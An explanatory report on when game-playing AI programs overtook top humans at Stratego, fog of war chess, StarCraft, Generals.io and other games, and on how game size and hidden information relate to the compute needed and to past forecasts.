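Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, keeps a list of all the positions that fit what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them. It drops positions that are relevant only through longer chains of "I think that you think". It then builds a tree from the remaining positions, solves it with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, and keeps expanding it until time runs out. Dropping those positions has no general guarantee of correctness, but it works well in practice. Around August 2024, Obscuro beat the top-ranked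 human 16–4 in 20 fast games. It had already won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength. It ran on ordinary consumer hardware.

### How Ataraxos won at Stratego

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, made search work in Stratego by sampling possible arrangements of the hidden pieces instead of listing them all. It first played 163 million games against itself to learn how to set up and move its pieces. Early in training, it made large changes to its strategy, with a strong penalty that kept its play varied. The team later reduced both the penalty and the size of the changes so that the strategy could keep improving without cycling through the same strategies.

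The team then trained a second network, the belief network, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. It predicts them one at a time, so it makes at most 40 successive choices among 12 types and never has to consider all 10^33 arrangements. During a match, Ataraxos chooses each move in three steps:

1. The belief network generates a sample of likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
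2. For each possible move, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 plies, using its trained strategy for both sides, and averages its estimates of the resulting positions.
3. It makes moves with better averages more likely, but only within limits, and then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

The limits in the third step are essential. On the team's Elo scale, Ataraxos scored 2095 without search and 2218 with it. When the team removed the limit on how far search could depart from the trained strategy, the score fell to 1733. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, the search had found moves that worked only against its own model of the opponent.

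In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had time between games to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. At the world championship that August, the program won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. *Nature* published the results on 30 September 2026.

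Training cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. They based this partly on one DeepNash developer's memory of how long the run lasted.

### Does the amount of hidden information predict the dates?

The table compares five games in which a program has beaten leading players. It includes Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. Players can see where their opponent's pieces stand but not their types. Two of the eight pieces are identical, so there are only 8! / 2 = 20,160 ways to assign the types.

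| Game | Possibilities hidden from a player | Size of the game | When AI won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit hold'em | About 10^3 | 10^14 decision points | 2008 |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | About 10^3 | 10^160 decision points | January 2017 |
| Fog of war chess | Often 10^6, sometimes 10^9 | Probably close to chess | Around August 2024 |
| Stratego | 10^33 | Game tree of 10^535 | 2025 |
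| Barrage Stratego | 2 × 10^4 | No estimate | 2025 or 2026 |

AI mostly overtook humans later in games with more hidden information. The rank correlation is about 0.8, but with only five games, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in eight.

Total size gives a similar order where estimates exist, and comparing pairs of games suggests that both size and hidden information matter. AI overtook humans at no-limit poker nine years after limit poker. The two forms hide exactly the same cards, so hidden information cannot explain the delay, but the much larger number of possible bets in no-limit can. Fog of war chess is evidence that hidden information matters too. Its game tree should be close in size to that of ordinary chess, and therefore far smaller than Go's, but AI overtook humans at it seven years after Go and 27 years after Deep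 Blue's win at ordinary chess.

Limit hold'em is another reason to think hidden information caused a delay. It has fewer decision points than checkers has positions, but programs beat professionals at it 14 years after Chinook took the checkers title. Part of the 14-year gap may reflect a later start, since Moravčík and colleagues date the main line of work on poker to the late 1990s.

The comparison between no-limit poker and Go is harder to interpret, because their relative size depends on the measure. Moravčík and colleagues call them similar, comparing poker's 10^160 decision points with Go's 10^170 positions. Perolat and colleagues put poker at 10^164 and Go's game tree at 10^360. Comparing trees is fairer, because the count of poker decision points treats different betting histories separately, while the count of Go positions merges different routes to the same board. By that measure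 no-limit poker is much smaller than Go, yet AI overtook humans at both games at almost the same time, so hidden cards may have delayed AI at poker by several years.

Barrage Stratego does not fit either explanation well. It hides only about 15 times as many possibilities as poker, but no program beat its top players until Ataraxos, at least eight years after Libratus. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, and it used no search in three of those series. A lack of earlier effort seems the most likely reason for the wait. Effort probably mattered for fog of war chess too, which became popular only after a major chess website offered it. Obscuro also used the position evaluation from Stockfish, a leading program for ordinary chess, and so benefited from decades of other people's work.

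A lack of effort or computing power is a poor explanation for the delay in Stratego. DeepMind spent about 500 times as much on computing for DeepNash as Sokota's team spent on Ataraxos, and got a weaker program. DeepMind lacked a workable method in 2022. The amount of hidden information mattered so much between 2017 and 2025 because the best search methods needed an entry for every possibility. Ataraxos needs only a sample, so the number of possibilities is probably a worse guide to which games will be difficult in the future, at least where programmers can build a fast simulator.

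Sokota and colleagues also applied the approach to two card games. In Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, Ataraxos averaged between 24.4 and 24.9 points out of 25, depending on the number of players, and outscored all earlier programs. In dou dizhu, a Chinese game in which two players team up against a third, it beat the two leading programs. Neither result gives a date for overtaking humans, because the team compared Ataraxos only with other programs.

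Bridge has no clear date either. A player who sees 13 cards faces about 8 × 10^16 possible arrangements of the other 39, which puts bridge between fog of war chess and Stratego. Once play begins and one hand is turned face up, the declarer, who plays that hand as well as their own, faces only about ten million. In March 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals. But the event covered only this phase, not the earlier bidding, when partners exchange information about their cards and far more is hidden.

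## Has AI overtaken humans at StarCraft?

AI has reached expert level at StarCraft but has not clearly overtaken the best humans. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server, but it could not beat the best player in the world. DeepMind then declared the challenge complete, so the lack of a decisive victory may be due more to limited effort than to the size of the game.

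### How large is StarCraft?

In StarCraft, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. The best-known estimates of its size are for the original 1998 game, but AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II.

*A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* lists several ways StarCraft differs from chess. Both players act at the same time, and their orders take time to carry out. The game advances 24 times a second, so a player has about 42 milliseconds before the position changes. Players can't see the whole map, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. Each player can control up to 200 units.

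The largest published figure for StarCraft, 10^1685 positions, comes from the same survey. It assumes 400 units on a map of 128 × 128 squares, which gives each unit 16,384 possible locations:

16,384^400 ≈ 10^1685

This counts only where the units are. Including their health and current orders would make the number larger. But the formula also treats every unit as different. If all 200 units on each side were identical, swapping two of them would change nothing, and the count would fall to about 10^936. The assumed number of units matters even more. Ontañón and colleagues note that a map may hold 50 to 400 units. With 50 units, the formula gives only 10^211 positions, which is still more than Go's 10^170. Another published figure, more than 10^270, matches the formula's result for about 64 units.

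DeepMind's figure of 10^26 is the number of choices AlphaStar has each time it acts. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the program picks one of several hundred action types, the units that will carry it out, a target, and when to act next. The corresponding figures are 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go.

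| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 10^1685 | Ways to place 400 units on one map |
| More than 10^270 | Positions, equivalent to placing about 64 units |
| 10^50 to 10^200 | Combinations of orders to all of a player's units in one frame |
| 10^26 | Choices for a single AlphaStar action |

The last two rows imply game trees of very different sizes, even counting only one player's choices. A 25-minute game has 36,000 frames, so 10^50 choices per frame give a tree of 10^1,800,000. AlphaStar acts about once every 370 milliseconds, or about 1,600 times in a ten-minute game, so 10^26 choices per action give about 10^42,000. Both trees are far larger than Go's 10^360, but many of the choices barely differ. Vinyals and colleagues found that distinct actions often produce similar or even identical behaviour. For example, sending a soldier one step further left rarely matters.

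### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

A program that starts with random actions would have to make thousands of choices before it had a win or loss to learn from. Even a competent program may never find a new strategy by trial and error. For example, a program that has learned to fight well with ground units will play worse when it first tries to build aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them, so it will go back to ground units.

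DeepMind therefore began by training a neural network to imitate humans by predicting each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. That alone made it better than 84% of human players. It then improved by playing against other versions of itself, with a reward for winning and a penalty for departing too far from its imitation of humans. In some games it also got a reward for following a building plan taken from a human game.

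Data from human games was essential to the method. In a simplified test with one map and one type of opponent, the full method scored 1,540 on the team's Elo scale. Without human data it scored 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" computer opponent.

Ordinary self-play can go round in circles, as it can in Stratego. DeepMind's answer was a "league" that kept copies of earlier versions as opponents and trained some agents to find weaknesses in others:

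- Main agents learned to beat everyone in the league, including their own earlier versions.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents to expose their flaws.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that no one in the league could beat.

The main agents played their most difficult opponents most often. In the simplest version of the rule, an agent's chance of playing an opponent is proportional to how often it fails to beat that opponent, so it never plays one it always beats. An agent that beats one opponent 90% of the time and another 50% of the time would play the second five times as often, since 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

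The final league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and saved almost 900 versions.

### The dispute over speed and camera view

DeepMind tested an early version of AlphaStar against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It played only one of the game's three races, the Protoss, and only on one map. TLO normally played a different race, but MaNa was a Protoss specialist.

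| Date | Opponents | AlphaStar's view | AlphaStar's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2018 | TLO | Whole map | Won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | MaNa | Whole map | Won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa | Movable camera | Lost the only game |
| Summer 2019 | High-ranking players on the European server | Movable camera | Won 61 of 90 games |

Many viewers thought AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through speed, but DeepMind credited the wins to better decisions. It reported in *AlphaStar* (January 2019) that the program averaged 277 actions a minute and MaNa averaged 390. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for AI Impacts, found that MaNa was fastest early in the second game, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where it gave precise orders to individual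 units.

Korzekwa also measured five-second bursts in 15 games between professionals. The players typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and none clearly exceeded 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 on six occasions against MaNa. Korzekwa judged by eye which bursts belonged to combat, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is wide enough that speed probably had a substantial effect on the result.

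AlphaStar could also see more of the map at once than its human opponents. Both sides could see only what was near their own units, but a human sees one screenful at a time and has to move the camera to look elsewhere, while AlphaStar received information from the whole visible area at once. When DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera, MaNa beat it by exploiting an obvious flaw in how it managed its units. The camera may not have been the main reason it lost, since this version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December. DeepMind had also used a different version in every earlier game, so neither professional could learn one opponent's weaknesses and exploit them in a later game.

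Whether such advantages are unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Korzekwa wanted to know whether AI makes better decisions than people, which requires limits on its speed. An attacker using AI would have no reason to slow it down, so the unrestricted result is arguably more relevant to tasks like hacking. However, that result was a win over MaNa, who finished about 13th in the 2018 StarCraft II championship circuit, not over one of the very best players.

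### Grandmaster level in 2019

DeepMind consulted professional players about new limits on AlphaStar before testing it on Blizzard's European server in the summer of 2019. The program could take no more than 22 actions in five seconds and had to view the map through a camera. The game can count one of these actions as up to three, so the cap alone does not guarantee human speed. However, in the replays that Korzekwa examined, AlphaStar reached at most about 380 actions a minute, and its peaks came outside combat.

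AlphaStar kept some advantages over humans. It could select its units anywhere on the map and could aim at places outside the camera view more accurately. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, nevertheless considered the games fair. He told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, that the earlier version had often relied on a single type of unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that its strategies became more varied once DeepMind restricted its speed. Consistent with this, raising the action limit in training tests made AlphaStar slightly weaker, possibly because it spent more effort on controlling individual units and less on learning strategies.

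The final version played 30 games with each of the three races. Its ratings put it in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe. That would still leave up to 180 Europeans at or above its level. It lost 29 of its 90 games and often faced professionals. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019) reported that, unlike programs in chess and Go, it could not beat the world's best player.

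The test probably made AlphaStar look harder to beat than it was. Opponents had agreed that they might face it, but DeepMind hid which accounts it was using and changed them after players noticed a pattern. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. Players who later identified it in replays saw it trap its own units behind buildings and persist with failing tactics. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* article (October 2019), MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses. David Churchill, who had long worked on StarCraft programs as a researcher, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

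### OpenAI Five

An OpenAI program beat the best human team at Dota 2, a game comparable to StarCraft, but only under restricted rules. Two teams of five fight over a map, and each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. The program, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4% of its games against the public.

Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI simplified some of the rules and allowed only a subset of the heroes. OpenAI also wrote some of the program's behaviour by hand, and the program did not have to use a camera. OpenAI Five learned without human games, but its designers rewarded it for useful intermediate steps as well as for winning. The victory over OG is stronger evidence than AlphaStar's ladder rating in one respect, because OG were the world champions. But it doesn't give a date for AI overtaking humans at the full game,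 which allows many more combinations of heroes.

### Work since 2019

In 2019, DeepMind ended its main effort to beat human players at StarCraft, but research on the game continued. *TStarBot-X* (2020), from the Chinese company Tencent, tested league training with less computing power. DeepMind's *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) used the game to study learning from recorded matches.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang et al., 2023) makes the most ambitious claim. It describes its program, ROA-Star, as "superhuman" and says it needed orders of magnitude less computing power than AlphaStar. Huang and colleagues gave the exploiters specific goals, which made them better at finding weaknesses, and taught the agents to recognise an opponent's strategy during a game. But their comparison with AlphaStar covers only games between two Protoss players, so it cannot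 show that ROA-Star is better than the best humans at the full game.

General-purpose language models can now also play StarCraft II, though at a much lower level. In *JEV-Star* (2026), an agent using GPT-6 won both of its games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. AlphaStar's first imitation-trained version won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which DeepMind rated far below professional level.

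### A clearer result at Generals.io

Generals.io is a much simpler real-time war game that shares some of StarCraft's difficulties. Two players expand their armies across a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells and try to capture each other's base. They see only their own cells and the cells next to them, though a scoreboard shows each player's total land and army size. Every half-second, each player moves part or all of one stack of troops by one cell.

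*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four graphics processors. It always played against the current version of itself, with no human games, no league and no reward except for winning. At first, random play almost never led to a captured base, so the team placed the two bases close together and moved them further apart as the program improved.

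The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test on the public server. It also beat the two highest-rated humans. It won 189–67 (74%) against the player the community regards as the best ever, which is very strong evidence that the program is better. Its 32–18 win over the other is weaker evidence, since with only 50 games, its true win rate could be only slightly above half.

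In Generals.io, each side gets exactly one move per turn, so a program cannot win with the bursts of commands that caused the dispute over AlphaStar. The program can still decide more reliably than a person within half a second, but the two are much more closely matched in speed. The human standard is less certain in Generals.io, which has an active community of several thousand people. StarCraft has had professional players and tens of millions of dollars in prizes, so its best players have probably come closer to the limits of human ability.

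### Does StarCraft support the claim that larger games fall later?

StarCraft only weakly supports the claim that game complexity predicts when AI overtakes humans. AI beat the best humans at Go and two-player poker in 2017, but by 2019 it had not done so at StarCraft, which is larger and hides much of the map. The claim predicts this order, but DeepMind stopped after about three years, so nobody knows how much longer a clear victory would have taken.

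The claim is weaker if we look at expert level instead. AlphaStar reached that level in 2018 or 2019, at least three years before DeepNash did at Stratego, even though StarCraft has a far larger game tree and probably more hidden possibilities. Fifty hidden units could occupy the map in 10^211 ways, most of them implausible, compared with 10^33 arrangements of a Stratego opponent's pieces. StarCraft probably came first partly because AlphaStar could learn from nearly a million human games, while DeepNash relied entirely on self-play. StarCraft players can also scout for hidden information.

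The time AI took to improve does not clearly increase with a game's size either. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, compared with about 49 years to cross the human range in chess and more than 30 in Go. The StarCraft figure is rough. Its starting date of 1998 comes from private conversations with programmers, and its end point is AlphaStar's win over MaNa. Korzekwa labels that win "superhuman" in a table but claims only a broadly high professional level in the text. Passing the best players would add an unknown number of years.

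Generals.io also fits the claim poorly. A player with 20 stacks to choose from has about 160 possible moves a turn, and the program's practice games lasted about 730 turns. One player therefore has roughly 160^730, or 10^1,600, possible sequences of moves, far more than Go's game tree but far fewer than StarCraft's. Yet AI overtook humans at Generals.io seven years after reaching expert level at StarCraft. The small number of researchers working on Generals.io explains that delay better than the game's size does, especially since the successful training run took only a week.

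## Why does a bigger game cost more to master, and why so much less than its size suggests?

A bigger game takes more computation to master, but the computation needed grows far more slowly than the number of positions. A neural network applies what it learns in one position to many similar ones, so a program can play extremely well after seeing a tiny fraction of them. Size more directly affects how hard a game is to solve, and the best-known theory of how size matters is about solving.

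### Solving a game

Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) asked which features of a two-player perfect-information game matter most for solving it. They divided games into four groups by whether each measure of size is low or high. The examples in the first three rows come from *Games solved* (Hsu, 2013), a set of lecture notes on their survey. Qubic is tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, and renju is gomoku with some moves forbidden to the first player.

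| Positions | Game tree | How to solve the game | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Small | Any method | Connect Four, Qubic |
| Few | Large | Brute force, if at all | Nine men's morris |
| Many | Small | Knowledge of the game, if at all | Gomoku, renju |
| Many | Large | No method available in 2002 | Chess, Go |

The main brute-force method, retrograde analysis, starts from finished games, finds every position from which a player can win in one move, then in two, and works backwards until every position has a value. It has to store all the positions, so it suits games with few of them. Nine men's morris required about 7.7 billion entries.

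Gomoku has far too many positions for that, but a program can limit its search to moves that threaten an immediate win, which leave the opponent very few sensible replies. *Solving games* (Heule and Rothkrantz) reports that the proof of a first-player win stores moves for 138,790 positions, out of about 10^105.

Van den Herik and colleagues concluded that the size of the tree, which they call decision complexity, matters more than the number of positions. They also found that games in which moving first is a large advantage are easier to solve.

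Heule and Rothkrantz doubt that either measure explains much. Of the eight solved games they list, Qubic was the first to be solved, in 1980. Awari, an African game of sowing seeds into pits, is smaller on both measures but was solved last, more than 20 years later. Qubic was easier partly because its 192 symmetries reduce the 249,984 possible sequences of three opening moves to seven distinct ones.

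Across the eight games, the rank correlation between size and solving date is about 0.1 when size means the game tree and −0.2 when it means the number of positions. For the six games with a known proof size, the correlation between proof size and date is nearly 0.8, but nobody knows the size of a proof before finding it. These figures exclude unsolved games such as chess and Go, which have large trees and many positions. Size therefore seems to set an upper limit on what people can solve, even if it predicts little about solving dates below that limit.

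Beating humans is a separate question. Programs are superhuman at chess and Go, though nobody has solved either game. According to Müller, the largest Go boards that researchers had solved by November 2023 had 30 points, compared with 361 on a full board.

### Changing only the size of the board

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is the cleanest test of how size affects play, because it varied the board size in Hex and kept the rules the same. Jones used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method that learns a game from its rules alone. For each position, a neural network estimates who will win and which moves are promising. A search uses those estimates to choose moves as the program plays against itself. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, and the better network makes the next search stronger.

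Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones stopped at 9 × 9 because it was the largest board on which the program MoHex plays perfectly, and perfect play provided a fixed standard for comparison. For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating any network achieved with a given amount of training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used.

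The curves had the same shape on every board. The best rating stayed at the level of random play for a while, then climbed steadily and levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times as much compute added about 510 Elo points, enough to win about 95% of games against the weaker version. Widening the board by one cell lowered the best rating by about 430 points at the same compute. Making up that loss takes about seven times as much compute (10^(430/510) ≈ 7).

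Each cell is empty, black or white, so an n × n board has at most 3^(n²) arrangements. The table compares the growth in arrangements with the growth in compute needed for perfect play, setting the 3 × 3 board to 1.

| Board | Arrangements | Compute for perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 2.0 × 10^4 | 1 |
| 4 × 4 | 4.3 × 10^7 | 7 |
| 5 × 5 | 8.5 × 10^11 | 49 |
| 6 × 6 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 343 |
| 7 × 7 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2,401 |
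| 8 × 8 | 3.4 × 10^30 | 16,807 |
| 9 × 9 | 4.4 × 10^38 | 117,649 |

From the smallest board to the largest, the number of arrangements grows by a factor of about 10^34 and the compute by a factor of about 10^5. The gap widens with each step because compute grows exponentially with the width of the board, while the number of arrangements grows exponentially with its area. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, for example, multiplies the arrangements by about 130 million but the compute by only seven, the same factor as in earlier steps.

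On the 3 × 3 board, a training run could use up to 400 million positions, enough to see every arrangement about 20,000 times. On the 9 × 9 board the limit was two billion, or about one for every 10^29 arrangements. The best networks still scored evenly against MoHex. A network with about 500,000 adjustable numbers was enough for this, and the fastest run took just under three hours on one consumer graphics card. "Perfect" here means matching a perfect player over 128 games. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is a reason to doubt that the network would find the right move in every possible position.

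Perfect play is also a much higher standard than beating people. If the sevenfold rule held up to 19 × 19, perfect play on that board would take 7^10, or about 280 million, times as much compute as on 9 × 9. That is nearly 100,000 years on Jones's graphics card. The Polygames team, whose program beat a top-ranked human on 19 × 19, typically used about 12 years of processor time, spread over 500 processors. The extrapolation goes far beyond Jones's data, and the processors were different, but the gap still suggests that programs can overtake humans with a tiny fraction of the compute needed for perfect play.

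### What the extra compute buys

Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same thing happens if each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this kind of independent sampling as a baseline, because it gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Hex networks gained about 500, so training was a somewhat more efficient use of extra compute than drawing more random numbers.

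More training can also replace some of the search during play. On the 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times as much training compute reached the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search.

Jones warned that the smooth results might be specific to Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) ran similar tests on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five-in-a-row in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Connect Four offers at most 7 moves a turn and Pentago up to 288. Raising those numbers to the power of each game's average length gives game-tree sizes of about 10^21 and 10^41. Yet the agents improved at nearly the same rate in both games, gaining about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute.

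Tree size therefore had no visible effect on how fast play improved with more compute, but it can still affect how much compute a program needs in total. In Hex, a larger board raised the compute needed to reach a given level of play but did not slow the rate of improvement as compute increased. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the same pattern in single-player tasks, where harder tasks need more compute but performance improves at a similar rate. Neumann and Gros could not explain why play improved more than twice as fast in Hex as in their two games, but they suggested that the type of game or the design of the networks might be responsible. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that few studies of this kind exist.

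The shape of a game's tree can matter more than its size. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), larger networks played checkers and Oware (another name for awari) better up to a point, then worse. Pieces leave the board in both games, so many different games end in the same few positions, which come up very often in training. At Oware, the largest networks became better at these easy endings and worse at the openings, which matter more. Neumann and Gros think this probably caused the decline, though the evidence is weaker for checkers. In Connect Four and Pentago, where players only add pieces, larger networks kept improving until they approached perfect play.

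### AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go

DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately on each game with almost the same settings, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games. The table shows how long it took to pass a leading program in each game, according to *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Each training step uses 4,096 positions. The table's figure for the number of chess positions is the estimate in Hsu's notes, which is lower than Allis's.

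| Game | Positions | Game tree | Program passed | Time | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 10^46 | 10^123 | Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 |
| Shogi | 10^71 | 10^226 | Elmo | 2 hours | 110,000 |
| Go | 10^170 | 10^360 | AlphaGo (the version that beat Lee Sedol) | 30 hours | 74,000 |

Training time did not consistently increase with game size. Shogi is larger than chess but took half as long. Go, the largest of the three, took the most hours but the fewest training steps, while chess, the smallest, took the most steps.

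The figures for Go are less certain than the others. The preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), gave 8 hours and 165,000 steps. Hiroshi Yamashita pointed out on a mailing list for Go programmers that the full training run had also changed between the two versions, from 34 hours to 13 days, and the number of games from 21 million to 140 million. In both versions, Go took longer than chess but needed fewer steps.

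The opponents also set very different standards. Stockfish was far stronger than any human, while this version of AlphaGo was about a year and a half old and DeepMind had already built much better ones, so we can't tell from the table how long AlphaZero took to pass the best human at each game.

The full training runs avoid that problem, because all three lasted 700,000 steps. They took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. Go therefore took about 35 times as long as chess, although it has about 10^124 times as many positions. It took longer because games of Go last longer and its positions take more time to process, at about 200 milliseconds a move in self-play compared with 40 for chess.

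### How a network generalises across positions

A table needs a separate entry for each position, but a neural network calculates its estimate for every position from the same set of adjustable numbers. When training changes those numbers after one game, the estimates for similar positions change too, including positions the program has never seen.

AlphaZero's network detects the same small patterns everywhere on the board, which works better the more regular the game is. Silver and colleagues explain that this suits Go, where the rules are the same at every point and depend on which points are adjacent. It suits chess less well, because pawns move differently from their starting squares and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Go's board is much larger than chess's, but what the network learns in one corner is useful in the others.

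Good estimates also reduce the need for search. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, a thousandth of Stockfish's rate, yet it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in their 1,000-game match.

Programs also don't need to play every position equally well, because some come up far more often than others. In Neumann and Gros's Connect Four and Pentago games, the tenth most common position came up roughly a tenth as often as the most common one. The networks' estimates were most accurate for the positions that came up most often.

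### Irpan's objection to counting positions

Alex Irpan (2016) argued that a common comparison in news reports about AlphaGo, between the number of Go positions and the number of atoms in the universe, confuses a game's size with its difficulty. In Irpan's counterexample, two players take turns removing one or two rocks from a pile, and a player who cannot move loses. The pile can be any size, so the game has infinitely many positions. But a player who always leaves a multiple of three will win, so only three kinds of position matter.

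Irpan argues that difficulty depends on how well experience of some positions carries over to others. A computer that examines a billion chess positions covers almost none of the total, so the problem would hardly change if chess had 10^120 positions.

The rock game is unusual, though, because it has a one-line winning rule, and people don't hold world championships in such games. Among games without one-line rules for winning, size could still be a rough guide to difficulty. Jones's experiment shows that a larger board raises the compute needed to master a game when nothing else changes. Irpan's claim about chess is therefore too strong if the extra positions come from a larger board. The compute needed would rise, but by far less than the number of positions.

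That answer works for different sizes of the same game. Different games also vary in how regular they are and in whether a network can learn the regularity. Zhou and Riis (2022) tested this in *Impartial Games* with Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move loses if every column contains an even number of ones, and wins otherwise. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses.

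A few lines of code can apply this rule to any number of heaps, but Zhou and Riis found that AlphaZero-style training could handle fewer than ten. With heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, ten-heap Nim has about 3.7 billion positions, far fewer than 9 × 9 Hex. Nim is hard to learn because changing one heap can reverse the result, and hiding even a small part of the board can make it impossible to tell who is winning. A network that has learned only part of the pattern therefore does no better than guessing. In Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead.

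Regularity may also explain why AI overtook humans at Go so long after chess. In chess, counting each side's pieces gives a useful estimate of who is ahead, and programmers could write that into Deep Blue's predecessors decades before neural networks worked well. Irpan notes that Go has nothing so simple, and Plaat says that nobody found a successful hand-written method, so programs had to learn to judge positions from data or self-play. Go's larger size may have mattered much less than the lack of a simple way to score a position. Once programs could learn to score positions, AlphaZero needed little more than a day of training to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

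## How accurate were forecasts of when AI would win at games?

Specialists predicted roughly which games AI would win first, but their dates were much less reliable. They were mostly right about how strong programs would be ten years later. The worst errors were in predictions of when a program would beat the best Go players.

### The 1990 forecasts for 2000

In *Which games will survive?* (1991), Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg sorted fifteen games by how well they expected programs to play in 2000. They made the forecasts in 1990, and Allis reprinted and explained them in 1994. The table compares the forecasts with what happened.

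| Level predicted for 2000 | Games that reached it | Games that fell short or are hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Connect Four, Qubic, nine men's morris, gomoku | Awari |
| Clearly better than the best humans | Checkers, Othello, Scrabble | Backgammon, renju |
| Level with the world champion | Chess | Draughts (10 × 10 board) |
| Better than most human players | Chinese chess | Bridge |
| Amateur | Go | |

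Ten of the fifteen forecasts were right, although Connect Four and Qubic had already been solved by 1990. Two of the misses were small. Awari was solved in 2002, and backgammon programs were about level with the best players by 1998 rather than clearly ahead. Renju is hard to score because Allis later described the forecast as a compromise between two versions of the game.

The forecasts for draughts and bridge were less accurate. The leading draughts program, Truus, ranked around 40th in the world in about 1994, and in 2012 the former world champion Alexander Schwarzman beat another program, Maximus, with one win and five draws. Allis conceded in 1994 that the bridge forecast looked somewhat optimistic, since the best programs played at amateur level at most.

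The forecasts agree well with game size, with larger games placed at lower levels of play. Excluding renju, which has two versions, seven of the games that the forecasters ranked by playing strength have published sizes. For these seven, the rank correlation between predicted level and size is about 0.9 using the number of positions and 0.7 using tree size. But the forecasters also knew how well programs already played, and ranking the games by that would have given much the same order.

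Allis expected people to stay ahead at bridge and Go for at least another decade. His main reason was that programs could not learn from experience, rather than the size of the games. A Go novice who had played a few hundred games could beat the best program of the time. Allis also expected Chinese chess programs to trail chess programs because fewer people worked on them, and the forecasters ranked backgammon above chess even though backgammon has a larger game tree.

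### The 2000 forecasts for 2010

Van den Herik and colleagues published a second set of forecasts in their 2002 survey of solved games. The new set added several games, including Lines of Action, in which players try to connect all their pieces, and Amazons, in which they compete for territory by blocking squares.

| Level predicted for 2010 | Games that reached it | Games that fell short or are hard to judge |
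|---|---|---|
| Solved | Awari, checkers | Othello |
| Clearly better than the best humans | Chess, Scrabble, backgammon | Draughts, Lines of Action |
| Level with the world champion | | Chinese chess, 9 × 9 Go, Hex, Amazons |
| Better than most human players | Shogi | Bridge |
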